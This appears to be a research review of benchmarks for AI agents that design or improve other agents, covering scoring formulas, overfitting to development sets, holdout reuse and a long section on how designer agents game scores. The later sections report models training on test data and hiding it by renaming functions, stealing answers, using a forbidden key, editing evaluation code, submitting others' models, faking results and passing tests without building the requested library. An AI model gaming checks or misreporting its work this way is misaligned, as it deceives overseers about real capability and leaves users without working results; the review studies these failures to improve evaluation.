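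*$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (2026) requires the designer to work out what the customer wants, which a written request would already state. The designer must build a customer-service agent and piece together its requirements from business documents and a conversation with a client. The final score comes from held-out conversations between the built agent and simulated users, with limits on cost and on the choice of model.

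### Improving an agent that already works

AgentSWE's five optimisation tasks begin with a working agent and an existing benchmark:

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Development cases | Held-out cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts on the web | 50 | 100 |
| τ³ | Serving customers under company rules | 20 | 40 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | 10 | 40 |
| PinchBench | Office and productivity work | 20 | 40 |
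| OSWorld | Operating a desktop computer | 10 | 25 |

The designer can edit only the files that the task names (two for PinchBench). After up to five rounds, Wang and colleagues freeze the version with the best development score, so a bad last edit can't spoil a good version, as it can in a creation task. But choosing the best of five scores rewards luck when each score comes from as few as ten cases.

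The final score is the share of the remaining gap that the designer closes:

$$\gamma = \frac{J_1 - J_0}{100 - J_0}.$$

$J_0$ is the starting agent's score on the held-out cases, $J_1$ is the new version's score, and 100 is the target. If the starting agent scores 60 and the new version scores 64, the designer has gained 4 of the 40 points available, or 10% of the gap. The same 4 points would close only 5% of the gap for an agent that started at 20.

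Under this formula, the same drop in score counts for more when the starting agent is better. A fall from 60 to 50 counts as −25%, and a fall from 90 to 80 counts as −100%. One bad result can therefore cancel several modest gains in a designer's average.

The formula also depends on a reliable score for the starting agent, which is hard to get. Wang and colleagues scored the same PinchBench starting agent separately for each of five designers, and its score on the 40 held-out cases ranged from 21.3 to 67.7. They scored the new version alongside the starting agent in each run, which should cancel some of this variation, but a small gain or loss on PinchBench still means very little.

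In *AIE-Bench*, a meta-agent also proposes changes to an existing "target-agent". Wang and colleagues describe a set-up in which the target's scaffold is fixed at the start and rules limit what the meta-agent may change and how many trials it gets. The target can be another agent, which Mishra and colleagues call meta-improvement, or the meta-agent itself, which they call self-improvement. The tasks involve command-line work and calling software tools, and success is measured by how much the target improves over successive changes.

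Tight limits make designers easier to compare, because they all work on the same parts of the same agent, but such a test can't show whether a designer would have chosen a sensible architecture. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) uses the term "design freedom" for the room a test leaves for substantive choices, and its task covers the whole stack of agent development. AgentSWE's creation tasks also allow a lot of design freedom, while its optimisation tasks are closer to AIE-Bench.

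### Handing in a model or a training program

A designer could also improve an agent by training the model inside it. PostTrainBench covers post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. The designer receives one of four small base models, one of seven target benchmarks, internet access and ten hours on a single H100 graphics processor. It gets no starter code, training data or list of suggested techniques. It submits the trained model itself, and it may not train on the benchmark's test data, alter the evaluation or substitute another model.

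Rank and colleagues describe the final test set as held out, but the designer seems able to use it during development. In one session they reproduce, the designer runs an evaluation script for HumanEval, its target benchmark, and scores successive versions of its model on 150 problems before submitting one. It doesn't train on those problems, but it can use them to choose between versions, which the Meta-Agent Challenge rules out for its held-out set.

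To combine the seven benchmarks, Rank and colleagues first average each designer's scores over the four base models, which gives one score, $s_i$, per benchmark. They then weight each benchmark by

$$w_i = \frac{1}{s_i^{\text{instruct}} - s_i^{\text{base}}},$$

where $s_i^{\text{base}}$ is the score of the untrained base models and $s_i^{\text{instruct}}$ is the score of the versions that the models' own developers post-trained. The final score is $\sum_i w_i s_i / \sum_i w_i$.

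The weights correct for some benchmarks being much easier to improve than others. On BFCL, a test of calling software functions, the developers' versions score 85.0 and the base models 1.5. On GPQA, the scores are 36.2 and 8.5. The gap on BFCL is three times as large, so each point gained there counts a third as much. Matching the developers on any one of the seven benchmarks adds about 6.2 points to the overall score.

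Rank and colleagues replace a designer's result with the base model's score if a judge model classifies the run as cheating. In the Meta-Agent Challenge, Lu and colleagues leave flagged runs in the averages, on the grounds that none of the exploits raised a held-out score.

AI4AI-Bench goes one step further back, to the method of training. The designer gets one of ten research codebases, each of which implements a different kind of algorithm for training or modifying a model. It has four hours on a B300 graphics processor to improve the algorithm, and can check its ideas against a quick proxy measure as often as it likes. It hands in source code only. Chi and colleagues then run that code from scratch for up to 12 hours, score the last three saved versions of the resulting model and count the best. (Two of the ten tasks involve no training to begin with, so the code for those simply runs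 once.)

In AI4AI-Bench, the evaluators rerun the designer's code and score the weights it produces, so they know how those weights were obtained. In PostTrainBench, a designer submits finished weights, and somebody has to work out afterwards how it obtained them. The AI4AI-Bench evaluators also run the original code under the same conditions, so the baseline gets the same hardware, time and choice of three versions.

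On some tasks, development and the final test are not fully separate. The quick measure uses data from the same collection as the final evaluation, because running the full evaluation during development would take longer than the four-hour budget allows. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that the designer may therefore have seen some of the data used for its final score, even though it can never run the final evaluation.

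The ten tasks use measures that nobody could sensibly average, such as a success rate, an aesthetic score and a measure of prediction error. Chi and colleagues convert each result $x$ to a common scale:

$$\sigma(x) = \begin{cases} 0.1\,\dfrac{\varphi(x) - \varphi_{\perp}}{\varphi_b - \varphi_{\perp}} & \text{if } \varphi(x) \le \varphi_b, \\[2ex] 0.1 + 0.9\,\dfrac{\varphi(x) - \varphi_b}{\varphi^* - \varphi_b} & \text{if } \varphi(x) > \varphi_b. \end{cases}$$

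The function $\varphi$ converts each measure so that higher is better. As reference points, a model that has learned nothing ($\varphi_{\perp}$) scores 0, the original code ($\varphi_b$) scores 0.1 and the best possible result ($\varphi^*$) scores 1.

In one task, for example, the original code trains a model that solves 17% of its held-out problems. New code that raised this to 58.5% would close half the gap to 100% and score 0.55. Code that halved the success rate to 8.5% would score 0.05.

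For some measures, $\varphi$ has to correct for a nonlinear scale. The task of removing weights from a language model uses perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, for which 1 is perfect. A fall from 53.4 to 16.2 covers 71% of the distance to 1, but the underlying prediction error falls by only 30%, because perplexity grows exponentially with that error. Chi and colleagues therefore use the logarithm, which gives a score of 0.37.

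This scale works like AgentSWE's gap closure above the baseline, but the two create opposite incentives below it. In AI4AI-Bench, a designer that ruins the original algorithm loses at most 0.1, while one that improves it can gain up to 0.9, so bold attempts raise the score on average even if most of them fail. In an AgentSWE optimisation task, a designer with a good starting agent would often score higher by leaving it unchanged.

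### Which designers take the test, and how often?

The designer is also a model inside a scaffold, so the testers have to choose that scaffold too. Lu and colleagues run Claude, GPT and Gemini models in their own companies' coding tools, and open-weight models in Claude Code. Wang and colleagues put all five designers in OpenAI's Codex for their main comparison. Using the same tool removes one difference between designers, but it may favour the models its maker built it for. Chi and colleagues instead test 29 combinations of model, scaffold and reasoning effort, treating each as a separate entrant.

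The number of repeats also differs. Lu and colleagues run each designer three times in each domain and report the average and the spread. Rank and colleagues do the same for leading models in their own companies' tools, and run the rest once. AI4AI-Bench and AgentSWE's main comparison use one attempt per entrant and task, though Wang and colleagues also repeat eight of the AgentSWE tasks three times with three designers.

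Cost is the main obstacle to more repeats. A single run through PostTrainBench's 28 combinations of model and benchmark costs up to $840 in processor time, not counting the designer's own model calls. But one attempt is weak evidence of a designer's ability when its results vary as much as Kimi K2.5's did in the AIME task.

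## Why must the final score come from cases the designer has not seen?

Once a designer has used a score to choose between versions of an agent, that score is no longer a fair measure of the chosen version, even if the designer followed every rule.

### The best of twenty equal designs

Suppose a meta-agent working on the AIME task writes 20 programs that are all equally good. Each would solve 70% of an endless supply of such problems. On 60 development problems a program won't score exactly 70%, because it will be lucky with some problems and unlucky with others. The typical size of the deviation, called the standard error, is

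$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{60}} \approx 0.059.$$

The designer then delivers the program with the highest score. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the winner should score about $0.70 + 1.87 \times 0.059 \approx 0.81$ on the development problems. Its true success rate is still 70%, and the apparent gain of eleven points is luck that doesn't carry over. On 60 new problems, it will score around 0.70, give or take 0.059.

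Trying more designs inflates the best score further, but slowly. The best of 100 equally good programs would score about 0.85. Adding development problems helps more than trying fewer designs. With 600 problems, the best of 20 such programs would score only 0.735.

This calculation assumes that the 20 scores vary independently, but they don't, because all the programs attempt the same 60 problems with the same runtime model. If the set contains many problems that are easy for Qwen3-8B, all 20 scores rise together, which doesn't make any one program look better than the others. If the scores of any two programs have correlation $\rho$, the winner's expected excess shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. The expected best score falls from 0.81 to 0.78 at a correlation of 0.5, and to 0.75 at a correlation of 0.8.

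*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) finds that image classification models are so similar that a test set stays useful for longer than the simple theory predicts. The same is probably true of small variants of one scaffold. A designer that tries very different architectures is more likely to find one that scores well by chance.

### When each design depends on the last score

The 20 programs above could all have been written before any testing began. A real meta-agent reads a score, changes its program and tests again, so each design depends on the earlier feedback. This is adaptive reuse of the development set, and it can distort the score much more than choosing the best of a fixed set of programs.

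If $k$ designs are fixed in advance and tested on $n$ cases, a standard bound limits the probability that any score misses its true value by more than $\varepsilon$ to at most $2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. The guaranteed margin of error therefore grows only with $\sqrt{\log k / n}$, and going from 20 designs to 2,000 widens it by about 30%. But Blum and Hardt (2015) point out in *The Ladder* that the argument behind this bound fails when a design may depend on earlier scores.

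Suppose, as an extreme example, that the development set has 60 yes-or-no questions and the designer submits 100 lists of random answers. The best list would score about 66%. The designer can do much better by using all 100 scores. Reversing every answer in the lists that score below half makes them right slightly more often than wrong, like the lists that score above half. A majority vote of all 100 lists on each question should then score about 85% on the development set, but 50% on new questions.

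Each score revealed a little information about the answers, and the vote combined it. The excess now grows roughly with $\sqrt{k/n}$, until the score approaches 100%. Blum and Hardt give the same square-root growth for the error of the public leaderboard at Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions.

A meta-agent that keeps every prompt change that gets another question right is doing a much milder version of this. The square root describes what a determined designer could achieve, and ordinary use may fall far short of it. When Blum and Hardt examined the submissions to a real Kaggle competition, they found little overfitting, and most of the leaderboard's errors were within the range expected from chance.

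### Rationing the feedback

Telling the designer less can slow the damage. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork et al., 2015) proposes a "reusable holdout", which the analyst can query only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. The analyst can also freely examine an ordinary training set.

For each query, Thresholdout compares the average on the training set with the average on the holdout set. If they are close, it returns the training average, which the analyst could have worked out alone. If they differ by more than a noisy threshold, it returns the holdout average with random noise added. An analyst whose results generalise therefore learns almost nothing about the holdout set, so the set can be reused. Queries that expose overfitting do use it up. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of these queries that the mechanism can handle grows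 only with the square of the set's size.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm releases a new score only if it beats the previous best by a fixed step. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. It rounds each new score it releases to a multiple of the step. Suppose the step is 0.05 and the best AIME score so far is 0.70. A program that solves 43 of the 60 problems (0.717) receives a score of 0.70, as does one that solves 20. A program that solves 47 (0.783) receives 0.80.

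Because scores run from 0 to 1, a step of 0.05 allows only about 20 improvements, however many programs the designer submits. Relatively few sequences of feedback are therefore possible, and the bound for designs fixed in advance can be applied to all of them at once. The error of the best score then grows only as $(\log k/n)^{1/3}$. No method can do better than $(\log k/n)^{1/2}$.

These guarantees are too weak for the sets of cases that meta-agents use. For 60 cases, 20 submissions and a step of 0.1, Blum and Hardt's theorem allows an error of more than 0.8 at 95% confidence. Reducing the error to 0.2 would take over 4,000 cases. The guarantee also weakens when one participant holds several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of cases needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts, which would matter for a designer that runs several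 sessions in parallel.

An evaluation service should still allow fewer queries, return coarser scores, and report a new score only when it is a real improvement. The Meta-Agent Challenge does almost the opposite on its development set. It marks every answer right or wrong, and little except time limits the number of queries. AgentSWE caps the number of submissions but gives more detailed feedback on each.

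Allowing the designer fewer queries might hurt its results only a little. Lu and colleagues found that the number of evaluation calls barely predicted the final score, whereas designers that waited longer between calls tended to do better. This is only a correlation, and better designers may need fewer tests. Coarser feedback would probably hurt more, because a designer has to see what went wrong to fix it. In the Meta-Harness experiments, access to raw logs raised the median candidate's score from about 35% to 50%.

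It therefore makes sense to give the designer detailed feedback on the development set and none on the set used for the final score. A mechanism like the Ladder, which gives limited feedback, would fit best on a third set used to choose which version to deliver.

*SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) describes a system without this separation. A "Feedback-Agent", running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads the complete logs and scores from an agent's attempts at the evaluation data, then either rewrites the scaffold or trains the model inside it, gpt-oss-120b. On LawBench, where the agent matches each Chinese criminal case to one of 191 charges, accuracy rose from 13.5% to 50.0% through scaffold changes and to 70.1% after training.

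Hebbar and colleagues call the 913 LawBench test cases held out, but they also say that the training rewards came from running the model's programs on the test split, and they describe no further set for a final check. With 913 cases, luck in choosing among a few dozen versions would add only three or four points, so it can't explain most of the rise. But every training attempt was scored on the test split, and the effect of such repeated use can accumulate. Some of the benchmark's 5,332 training cases could have been used for feedback instead, which would have left the test cases untouched.

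The paper's other two tasks have no separate training split either. The goal of one is a fast program for a single fixed computation on one type of processor. A held-out set matters less there because the measured speed is what the user wants. The other task is to tune a method for cleaning up gene-expression data using the known answers for one dataset, and a user would want to know whether the method works on other datasets. Hebbar and colleagues acknowledge more generally that optimising the scaffold and the model against the same fixed grader can produce a combination that looks strong but is fragile.

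### How large is the gap in practice?

In AgentSWE, eleven creation runs ended development with scores of 90 or more, then averaged 9.9 on held-out cases. These runs somewhat overstate the usual gap, because selecting the runs with the highest development scores also selects lucky ones. To avoid this problem, a follow-up experiment by Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash build all ten creation agents again, with 25 minutes per case instead of ten. The last development score averaged 70.3, and the held-out score averaged 31.5.

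The development score was higher than the held-out score on every task, by 15 to 83 points. The largest drop was for a theorem-proving agent, which scored 100 on its development cases but solved one of six held-out cases. An agent for answering questions about documents did much better, scoring 98.8 on development cases and 81.2 on held-out cases.

Part of this gap arises because two development cases can't exercise a whole request, and an agent that lacks a feature will do well on cases that don't require it. Pointing out a defect also doesn't always lead to a fix. In eight of ten editing runs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro received development feedback identifying a violated requirement, but the finished product still violated that requirement on held-out cases.

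The optimisation tasks give a cleaner comparison because the development and held-out cases come from the same pool. Across 25 runs, the chosen version scored an average of 13.1 points higher than the starting agent on the development cases and 1.8 points higher on the held-out cases. In nine runs, the chosen version scored higher than the starting agent on the development cases but lower on the held-out cases.

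Choosing the version with the highest score could produce a difference of this size by luck. If five equally good versions had a success rate of one half and independent errors, the best score on 20 cases would be 13 points too high on average. In 19 of the 25 runs, the chosen version led the runner-up by at most one solved case, and eight of those were ties. Wang and colleagues also found agents tailored to the visible kinds of task in 14 runs, so luck is not the whole explanation.

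Two of those runs were on PinchBench, the set of office tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote special instructions for the kinds of task it could see, and had the agent choose among them by keywords in the request. Its second version raised the development score from 72.8 to 76.5, even though some visible tasks got much worse, including summarising a meeting, which fell from 97 to 0, and a spreadsheet task, which fell from 99 to 5. The designer noted these regressions, but its next three versions scored lower overall, so the second was kept under the rule of choosing the version with the best development score. It scored 8.1 points higher than the starting agent on the development cases but 15.2 points lower on the held-out cases.

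DeepSeek-V4-Pro used the same keyword method, gaining 59.4 points in development and losing 15.1 on held-out cases. PinchBench scores are very noisy, so the size of either loss is uncertain, and counting individual cases is more informative. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's version did worse than the starting agent on 20 held-out cases and better on six, which is unlikely to be chance. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's version did worse on 17 and better on seven, which is weaker evidence.

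Some improvements carried over, mostly on BrowseComp, the web-search benchmark. Held-out scores there rose by an average of 16 points, while those on the other four benchmarks fell by an average of 1.8. In the BrowseComp run by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the designer's first version scored zero on all 50 development questions. The designer found it had left out an authorisation header that every call needed. It restored the header, made the agent better at reading replies and revised the agent's research instructions. The revised agent scored 46 on the held-out questions, and the starting agent scored 18. These changes affect how the agent handles any question, whereas the PinchBench instructions were written for particular kinds of task.

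### Would more development cases help?

Two examples may cover too little of a request, so Wang and colleagues tested whether providing more would help. They gave the designer, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, zero, one, two or four development cases for two creation tasks, translating scientific PDFs and turning documents into slides. The designer built three agents under each condition, and the researchers tested every agent on the same four held-out cases.

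| Development cases | PDF translation | Slides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 (0.0) | 4.2 (7.2) |
| 2 | 34.3 (6.0) | 33.5 (15.0) |
| 4 | 33.2 (28.8) | 15.2 (1.8) |

*Average held-out score, with the standard deviation across three builds in brackets.*

Giving the designer two development cases instead of none made a large difference. With none, it had no examples and no feedback from the evaluation service, which gives feedback only on development cases. With four cases instead of two, results on PDFs did not improve and the average on slides was lower. With three builds per condition, neither result is strong evidence about the effect of the extra two cases, and the experiment doesn't show what providing 40 would do.

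Wang and colleagues also told the designer to write its own test cases and run the agent on them. The average score for PDFs rose from 39.2 to 48.9, which is within the variation between builds, and the average for slides hardly changed. The slide scores varied less, with the standard deviation falling from 12.6 to 4.5.

### Passing the tests without doing the job

A designer can also pass accurate tests without delivering what the customer asked for. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) gave a coding agent a working data table written in React, a framework for web interfaces, and asked it to rebuild the table in another framework, Angular. The result had to be a library, a set of components that other programs can reuse.

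A suite of 222 tests checked whether the new table behaved like the original. These tests can only examine components in use, so they ran on a demonstration page that was supposed to call the library. The agents were GitHub's Copilot running either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, with three runs under each of three conditions:

- The agent had no access to the tests.
- The agent could run the tests and see which ones failed, but the instructions described them as a development aid and not the goal.
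- The agent could run the tests, and the instructions did not include that warning.

The six agents without access to the tests passed between 148 and 189 of them. They delivered real libraries with features missing. Of the twelve agents that could run the tests, one never did, and it passed 161. The other eleven passed 221 or 222.

Ma and colleagues then checked whether the demonstration page used the library for row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. In seven of the eleven near-perfect runs, the page handled at least one of these itself, and the library's version was either unused or missing. One agent put everything in a single 1,758-line file and delivered no library. To confirm the finding, they replaced the library's resizing code with code that did nothing. All 29 resizing tests still passed in one GPT-5.5 run, while 12 of the 29 failed in a Claude run whose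 page did use the library.

Access to the tests was not always harmful. Four Claude runs with access built a working library that passed all 222 tests, which no agent managed without access. The study covers only one task and 18 runs, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. It does show that holding back some tests would not always be enough, because further tests of the table's behaviour on the same page would probably have passed too. Someone would have to try using the library in a new program to discover that it was missing.

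Ma and colleagues don't call this reward hacking, because the tests were accurate and the agents never saw their code. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses the term much more broadly. In each of its 30 programming tasks, the agent can see tests that check features one at a time, while the held-out tests combine those features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, and a held-out test would need all three in one query. The written specification requires the combinations to work, and a reference program passes every test. *SpecBench* defines the reward-hacking gap as the share of visible tests passed minus the share of held-out tests passed.

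The tested agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap for Claude Code was still 43 to 48 points, depending on the search method. Longer searches did not reliably reduce it. The gap also tended to be larger for bigger programs. Its 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. Program size explains only a small part of the variation ($R^2 = 0.21$).

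Some of these runs were plainly reward hacking. One agent produced a "compiler" of 2,900 lines that looked up memorised test inputs in a table. But a positive gap is better read as a measure of how much the visible score overstates the program's quality than as proof that an agent gamed the tests. Making features work together is harder than making each one work alone, so an honest program with bugs would also do better on the simpler tests.

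### How different should the held-out cases be?

Drawing both sets from one pool, as AgentSWE does for optimisation, makes the gap between their scores easy to interpret. An agent that nobody had tuned should do about equally well on both sets, provided the split doesn't favour either, so a consistent gap points to selection or overfitting. But both sets share the pool's peculiarities. If they contain bugs from the same codebase, an agent with detailed notes on that codebase will do well on both and may fail elsewhere. Lu and colleagues guard against this in their software-repair task by keeping the overlap between codebases small. A company that wants an agent for its own code would want those notes, though, so cases from the same codebase are the right test for it.

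The science task in the Meta-Agent Challenge goes much further by using Humanity's Last Exam for development and GPQA Diamond for the final test. An agent tuned to the quirks of one exam gets little benefit on the other, so this is a stronger test of whether a design transfers. Running the same baseline agent on both exams would help separate overfitting from the difference in difficulty. If the designer's agent led the baseline by ten points on the first exam and by one on the second, most of its advantage would not have transferred.

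Held-out cases can also be too different to be fair. If they test something that wasn't in the request, a low score may only mean that the designer failed to guess it. AgentSWE's creation tasks and SpecBench avoid this by testing requirements the designer has read, in situations it hasn't seen.

An evaluator with enough test cases could hold back two sets, one from the development pool and one from other sources. Lee and colleagues did roughly this for text classification with Meta-Harness, and the winning scaffold's lead was much smaller on the datasets from other sources.

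## How do meta-agents game the score, and how often?

A held-out score is fair only if the meta-agent can't access the held-out cases and the agent it designs solves them under the same limits as other agents. Meta-agents have tried to break both conditions, sometimes successfully. It is much less clear how often they do this. For example, Claude Opus 4.6's measured cheating rate ranges from zero to 76% depending on the test.

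### Five kinds of gaming

The known cases fall into five classes:

- Reaching the answers. The designer finds the correct answers to the cases that will score it, or trains a model on them. It can also guess repeatedly, since a service that marks each answer right or wrong will eventually confirm the correct one. This happens outside agent design too. NIST, the US standards agency, describes models that searched the web for benchmark answers, and reports that blocking one popular hosting site lowered performance by about 15%.
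- Using a forbidden or stronger model. The built agent calls something other than its assigned runtime model.
- Exceeding the budget. The designer or its agent uses more model calls or computing than the rules allow.
- Tampering with the grader. The designer changes the code that computes the score, or submits something that the code will misread.
- Handing in someone else's work. In PostTrainBench, the designer might submit a model that another team has already trained.

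One act can belong to two classes. For example, a designer that finds a stray access key and uses it to call a commercial model gets both a forbidden model and extra computing power. The classes describe acts, not motives, and some designers seem to have broken a rule by mistake.

### Refusing to attack, then breaking the rules

Lu and colleagues checked every run in the Meta-Agent Challenge with an auditing agent, a model that reads the files and logs of a finished run and judges whether the designer cheated. The auditing agent flagged five of 117 runs (three for each of 39 combinations of designer and domain), or about 4%. At least three of the five came from GPT-5.3-Codex, which had only 15 runs, so at least 20% of its runs were flagged. At least one other came from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

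None of these attempts raised a held-out score. Each of the three flagged GPT-5.3-Codex runs was the model's worst in its domain. In mathematics, the flagged run scored 1.7%, while the other two scored 25% and 38%. In software repair, the flagged run scored 6% and the other two about 41% each. Cheating may have used up time needed for honest work, or the designer may have turned to cheating because the honest work was going badly.

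GPT-5.3-Codex stole the 591 development questions and answers while Lu and colleagues were still building the benchmark. Hard-coding the stolen answers could have produced a perfect development score but would not have helped on the test, which uses a different exam.

Lu and colleagues also needed examples of cheating to check that their auditor would recognise it. They first asked the coding agents to find and exploit weaknesses in the evaluation system, but the agents refused almost every time. They then withheld the key that the built agent needs to call its runtime model, and seven of eight runs broke the rules. The eighth produced a valid program without the key, so it was still possible to complete the task honestly.

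This contrast suggests that a model's refusals are a poor guide to what it will do in the middle of a task. A direct request to attack an evaluation system resembles other harmful requests that models learn to decline. A designer that finds a key missing is only trying to finish its job, and looking for another key or another model may seem like ordinary troubleshooting. A developer who tested only the direct request would have concluded that these models don't attack evaluations.

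Seven out of eight is also a poor estimate of how often designers normally cheat, because Lu and colleagues set up the trial to provoke cheating. With only eight runs, the true rate under those conditions could be anything from about 47% to nearly 100%. But other work has also found frequent cheating. NIST describes "impossible" versions of common benchmarks, built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic, on which some leading models cheated in most cases.

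### Training on the test

Some of PostTrainBench's test data is on the web, where the designer can access it. When Rank and colleagues extended the benchmark to more designers, their judge model raised 23 flags for training on test data, across five designers.

Claude Opus 4.6 received 12 of the 23, in 84 runs. GPT-5.3-Codex received only one that Rank and colleagues consider substantive, and Gemini 3.1 Pro received none. Most of the others went to Kimi K2.5, which cheated on four benchmarks in various ways, and MiniMax M2.5, which cheated on two. Those two models had only 28 runs each, so they could have cheated at a higher rate than Opus 4.6 despite their smaller counts.

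Opus 4.6 was flagged for violations in 14% of its runs, mostly on one benchmark. Eight of the 12 flags came from its 12 runs on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. It was flagged only four times in its 72 runs on the other six benchmarks.

The violations ranged from blatant to debatable. MiniMax M2.5 trained its model on ten copies of an entire test set and wrote in a code comment that the aim was to overfit. Opus 4.6 put test problems into its training data and, in one case, changed the function names, which made the copying harder to spot. It also studied which test questions its model got wrong and wrote training examples to target those failures. In another run, it used a public dataset that happened to contain problems derived from HumanEval, a mistake that a human researcher could easily make.

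GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained three of the four base models on test data for BFCL, the function-calling benchmark, but this may also have been an honest mistake. The public copy of the benchmark stores its evaluation data under the name "train", and Rank and colleagues report that the designer often failed to notice this.

The other kinds of gaming were rarer. After several failed training attempts, Kimi K2.5 once submitted a ready-made model from the base model's developers and wrote in a script comment that it had done so. In early versions of the benchmark, Claude also downloaded a ready-made model, and a Codex agent altered the evaluation code to inflate its score. Rank and colleagues responded by adding explicit rules and the judge. In a later run, Claude noticed that the ready-made model would do well, but it reread its instructions and went back to the base model.

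During a long session, an agent can break a rule that it acknowledged earlier. Some evaluations need an access key to a commercial model for grading, and the rules forbid using the key for anything else. About two and a half hours into one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it was not allowed to use the key to generate training data. At about hour seven, after repeated failures, it did so. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the text the model could see.

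They also argue that more capable designers are better at finding ways to cheat, since Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most flags. The evidence is thin, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score (21.6, against 23.2 for Opus 4.6) and no flags.

### A shortcut left in the data

A designer in PostTrainBench has to find the test data itself, whereas *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) puts a shortcut into the data that every designer receives. The designer writes a program that predicts a value from 50 numerical features, and can score it on a public test set any number of times. A hidden test set without the shortcut shows whether any improvement was real. The designer builds a predictive model rather than an agent, but the cycle of editing and scoring is the same.

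In one task, every row of data belongs to an entity, such as a user or a device. Each entity has four rows in the training data and one in the public test set. The value to predict is

$$y = \beta^\top x + b_e + \text{noise},$$

where $x$ contains the features, $\beta$ is a fixed set of weights and $b_e$ is an offset that belongs to entity $e$ and has nothing to do with its features. The features account for about 40% of the variation in $y$, the offset for another 40% and noise for the remaining 20%.

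A model that learns $\beta$ can explain at most 40% of the variation. A program that looks up the entity's four known values and averages them also captures the offset. Its error is the 20% noise plus 5% from averaging four noisy values, so it should explain about 75%. The hidden set contains only new entities, so the program has no values to look up.

In another task, the public test set contains planted near-copies of the training rows. In the last task, the features are random and the labels are coin flips, so an agent can reliably score above 50% only by fitting the public labels.

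Seven agents made about 180 runs each, and half of the runs had an added rule against shortcuts. Two judge models classified an average of 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking.

| Agent | Without the rule | With the rule | Recognised the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% | 37.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% | 51.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% | 29.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% | 24.4% |
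| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% | 36.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% | 41.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% | 3.9% |

*The last column is the share of all an agent's runs, with and without the rule, that both judges called reward hacking and in which the agent named the shortcut or questioned its method.*

The judged rates are high partly because the definition is very broad. The judges also had to count a program with clean code if it did much better on the public set than on the hidden one. Ordinary regression can produce that gap by accident. The smallest version of the entity task has 80 training rows, four from each of 20 entities. The four rows are nearly identical, so a model with 50 weights has only about 20 distinct points to learn from and will fit the offsets even if nobody intended it to. Across the three tasks, the judged rate was 70.7% at this size and 47.9% with 100,000 rows.

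The last column of the table uses a stricter measure, which covers 404 of 1,258 runs (32%). It changes the order of the models, moving Sonnet 4.6 ahead of Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro from near the bottom to second.

Kimi K2.5's low rate is also misleading because the model recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs. In the rest, its judged rate was 46.8%.

The rule told agents to discard any gain that seemed to depend on leakage, duplicates or overlapping entities. It lowered the rate of runs judged to be reward hacking by only 6.2 percentage points overall, and most of that came from GPT-5.4. DeepSeek's rate rose, but the increase is within the range of chance. The rule changed what the agents wrote more than what they submitted. Among matched runs that the judges called reward hacking both with and without the rule, the share in which the agent called its own method invalid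 rose from 9.7% to 26.5%. Asking agents to label each experiment as valid or invalid made no clear difference.

Bans on specific acts may work better than a general appeal to validity. In a small PostTrainBench pilot by Prasad and colleagues, Claude cheated in four of five runs with the benchmark's explicit prohibitions removed and in none of four runs with them in place. The runs differed in length and base model, so the comparison is only suggestive.

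### When the honest route is harder

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) studied the shortcuts available to agents in an ordinary workspace. The tasks include cleaning data, searching logs and making programs faster. As in many public benchmarks, the agent can read the grading scripts and some files related to the answers. In one case, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a model, but submitted an empty model file with invented results.

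Thaman tested 13 models, all older than the current generation. The share of attempts with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and was 11.8% for OpenAI's o3.

Training seems to strongly affect how often models game the score. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share a base model, but V3 learned mainly from worked examples and R1-Zero from reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outcomes. V3's gaming rate was 0.6% and R1-Zero's was 13.9%, with a similar gap in all four families of tasks. Their training also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't establish that reinforcement learning caused the gap.

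The rate also rose when tasks had more steps, with a sharp jump at the fifth, the first step the agent can't check for itself because the grader uses hidden data. Harder versions of the tasks raised the rate further, although the available shortcuts stayed the same. Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 0% to 1.8% and o3's from 11.8% to 19.6%. Taken alone, the increase for Sonnet 4.5 could be chance, but none of the 13 models showed a decrease.

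Thaman concludes that models cheat when the shortcut is easier than honest work. This would also explain the runs with a missing key in the Meta-Agent Challenge. The *BAITBENCH* results partly fit this explanation. Larger tables made honest learning easier, and the overall cheating rate fell. The rate did not fall steadily in the entity task, where looking up known values stayed easy at every table size.

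Thaman made cheating harder by restricting access to files, protecting the grading code and verifying each step. These controls reduced the average cheating rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%.

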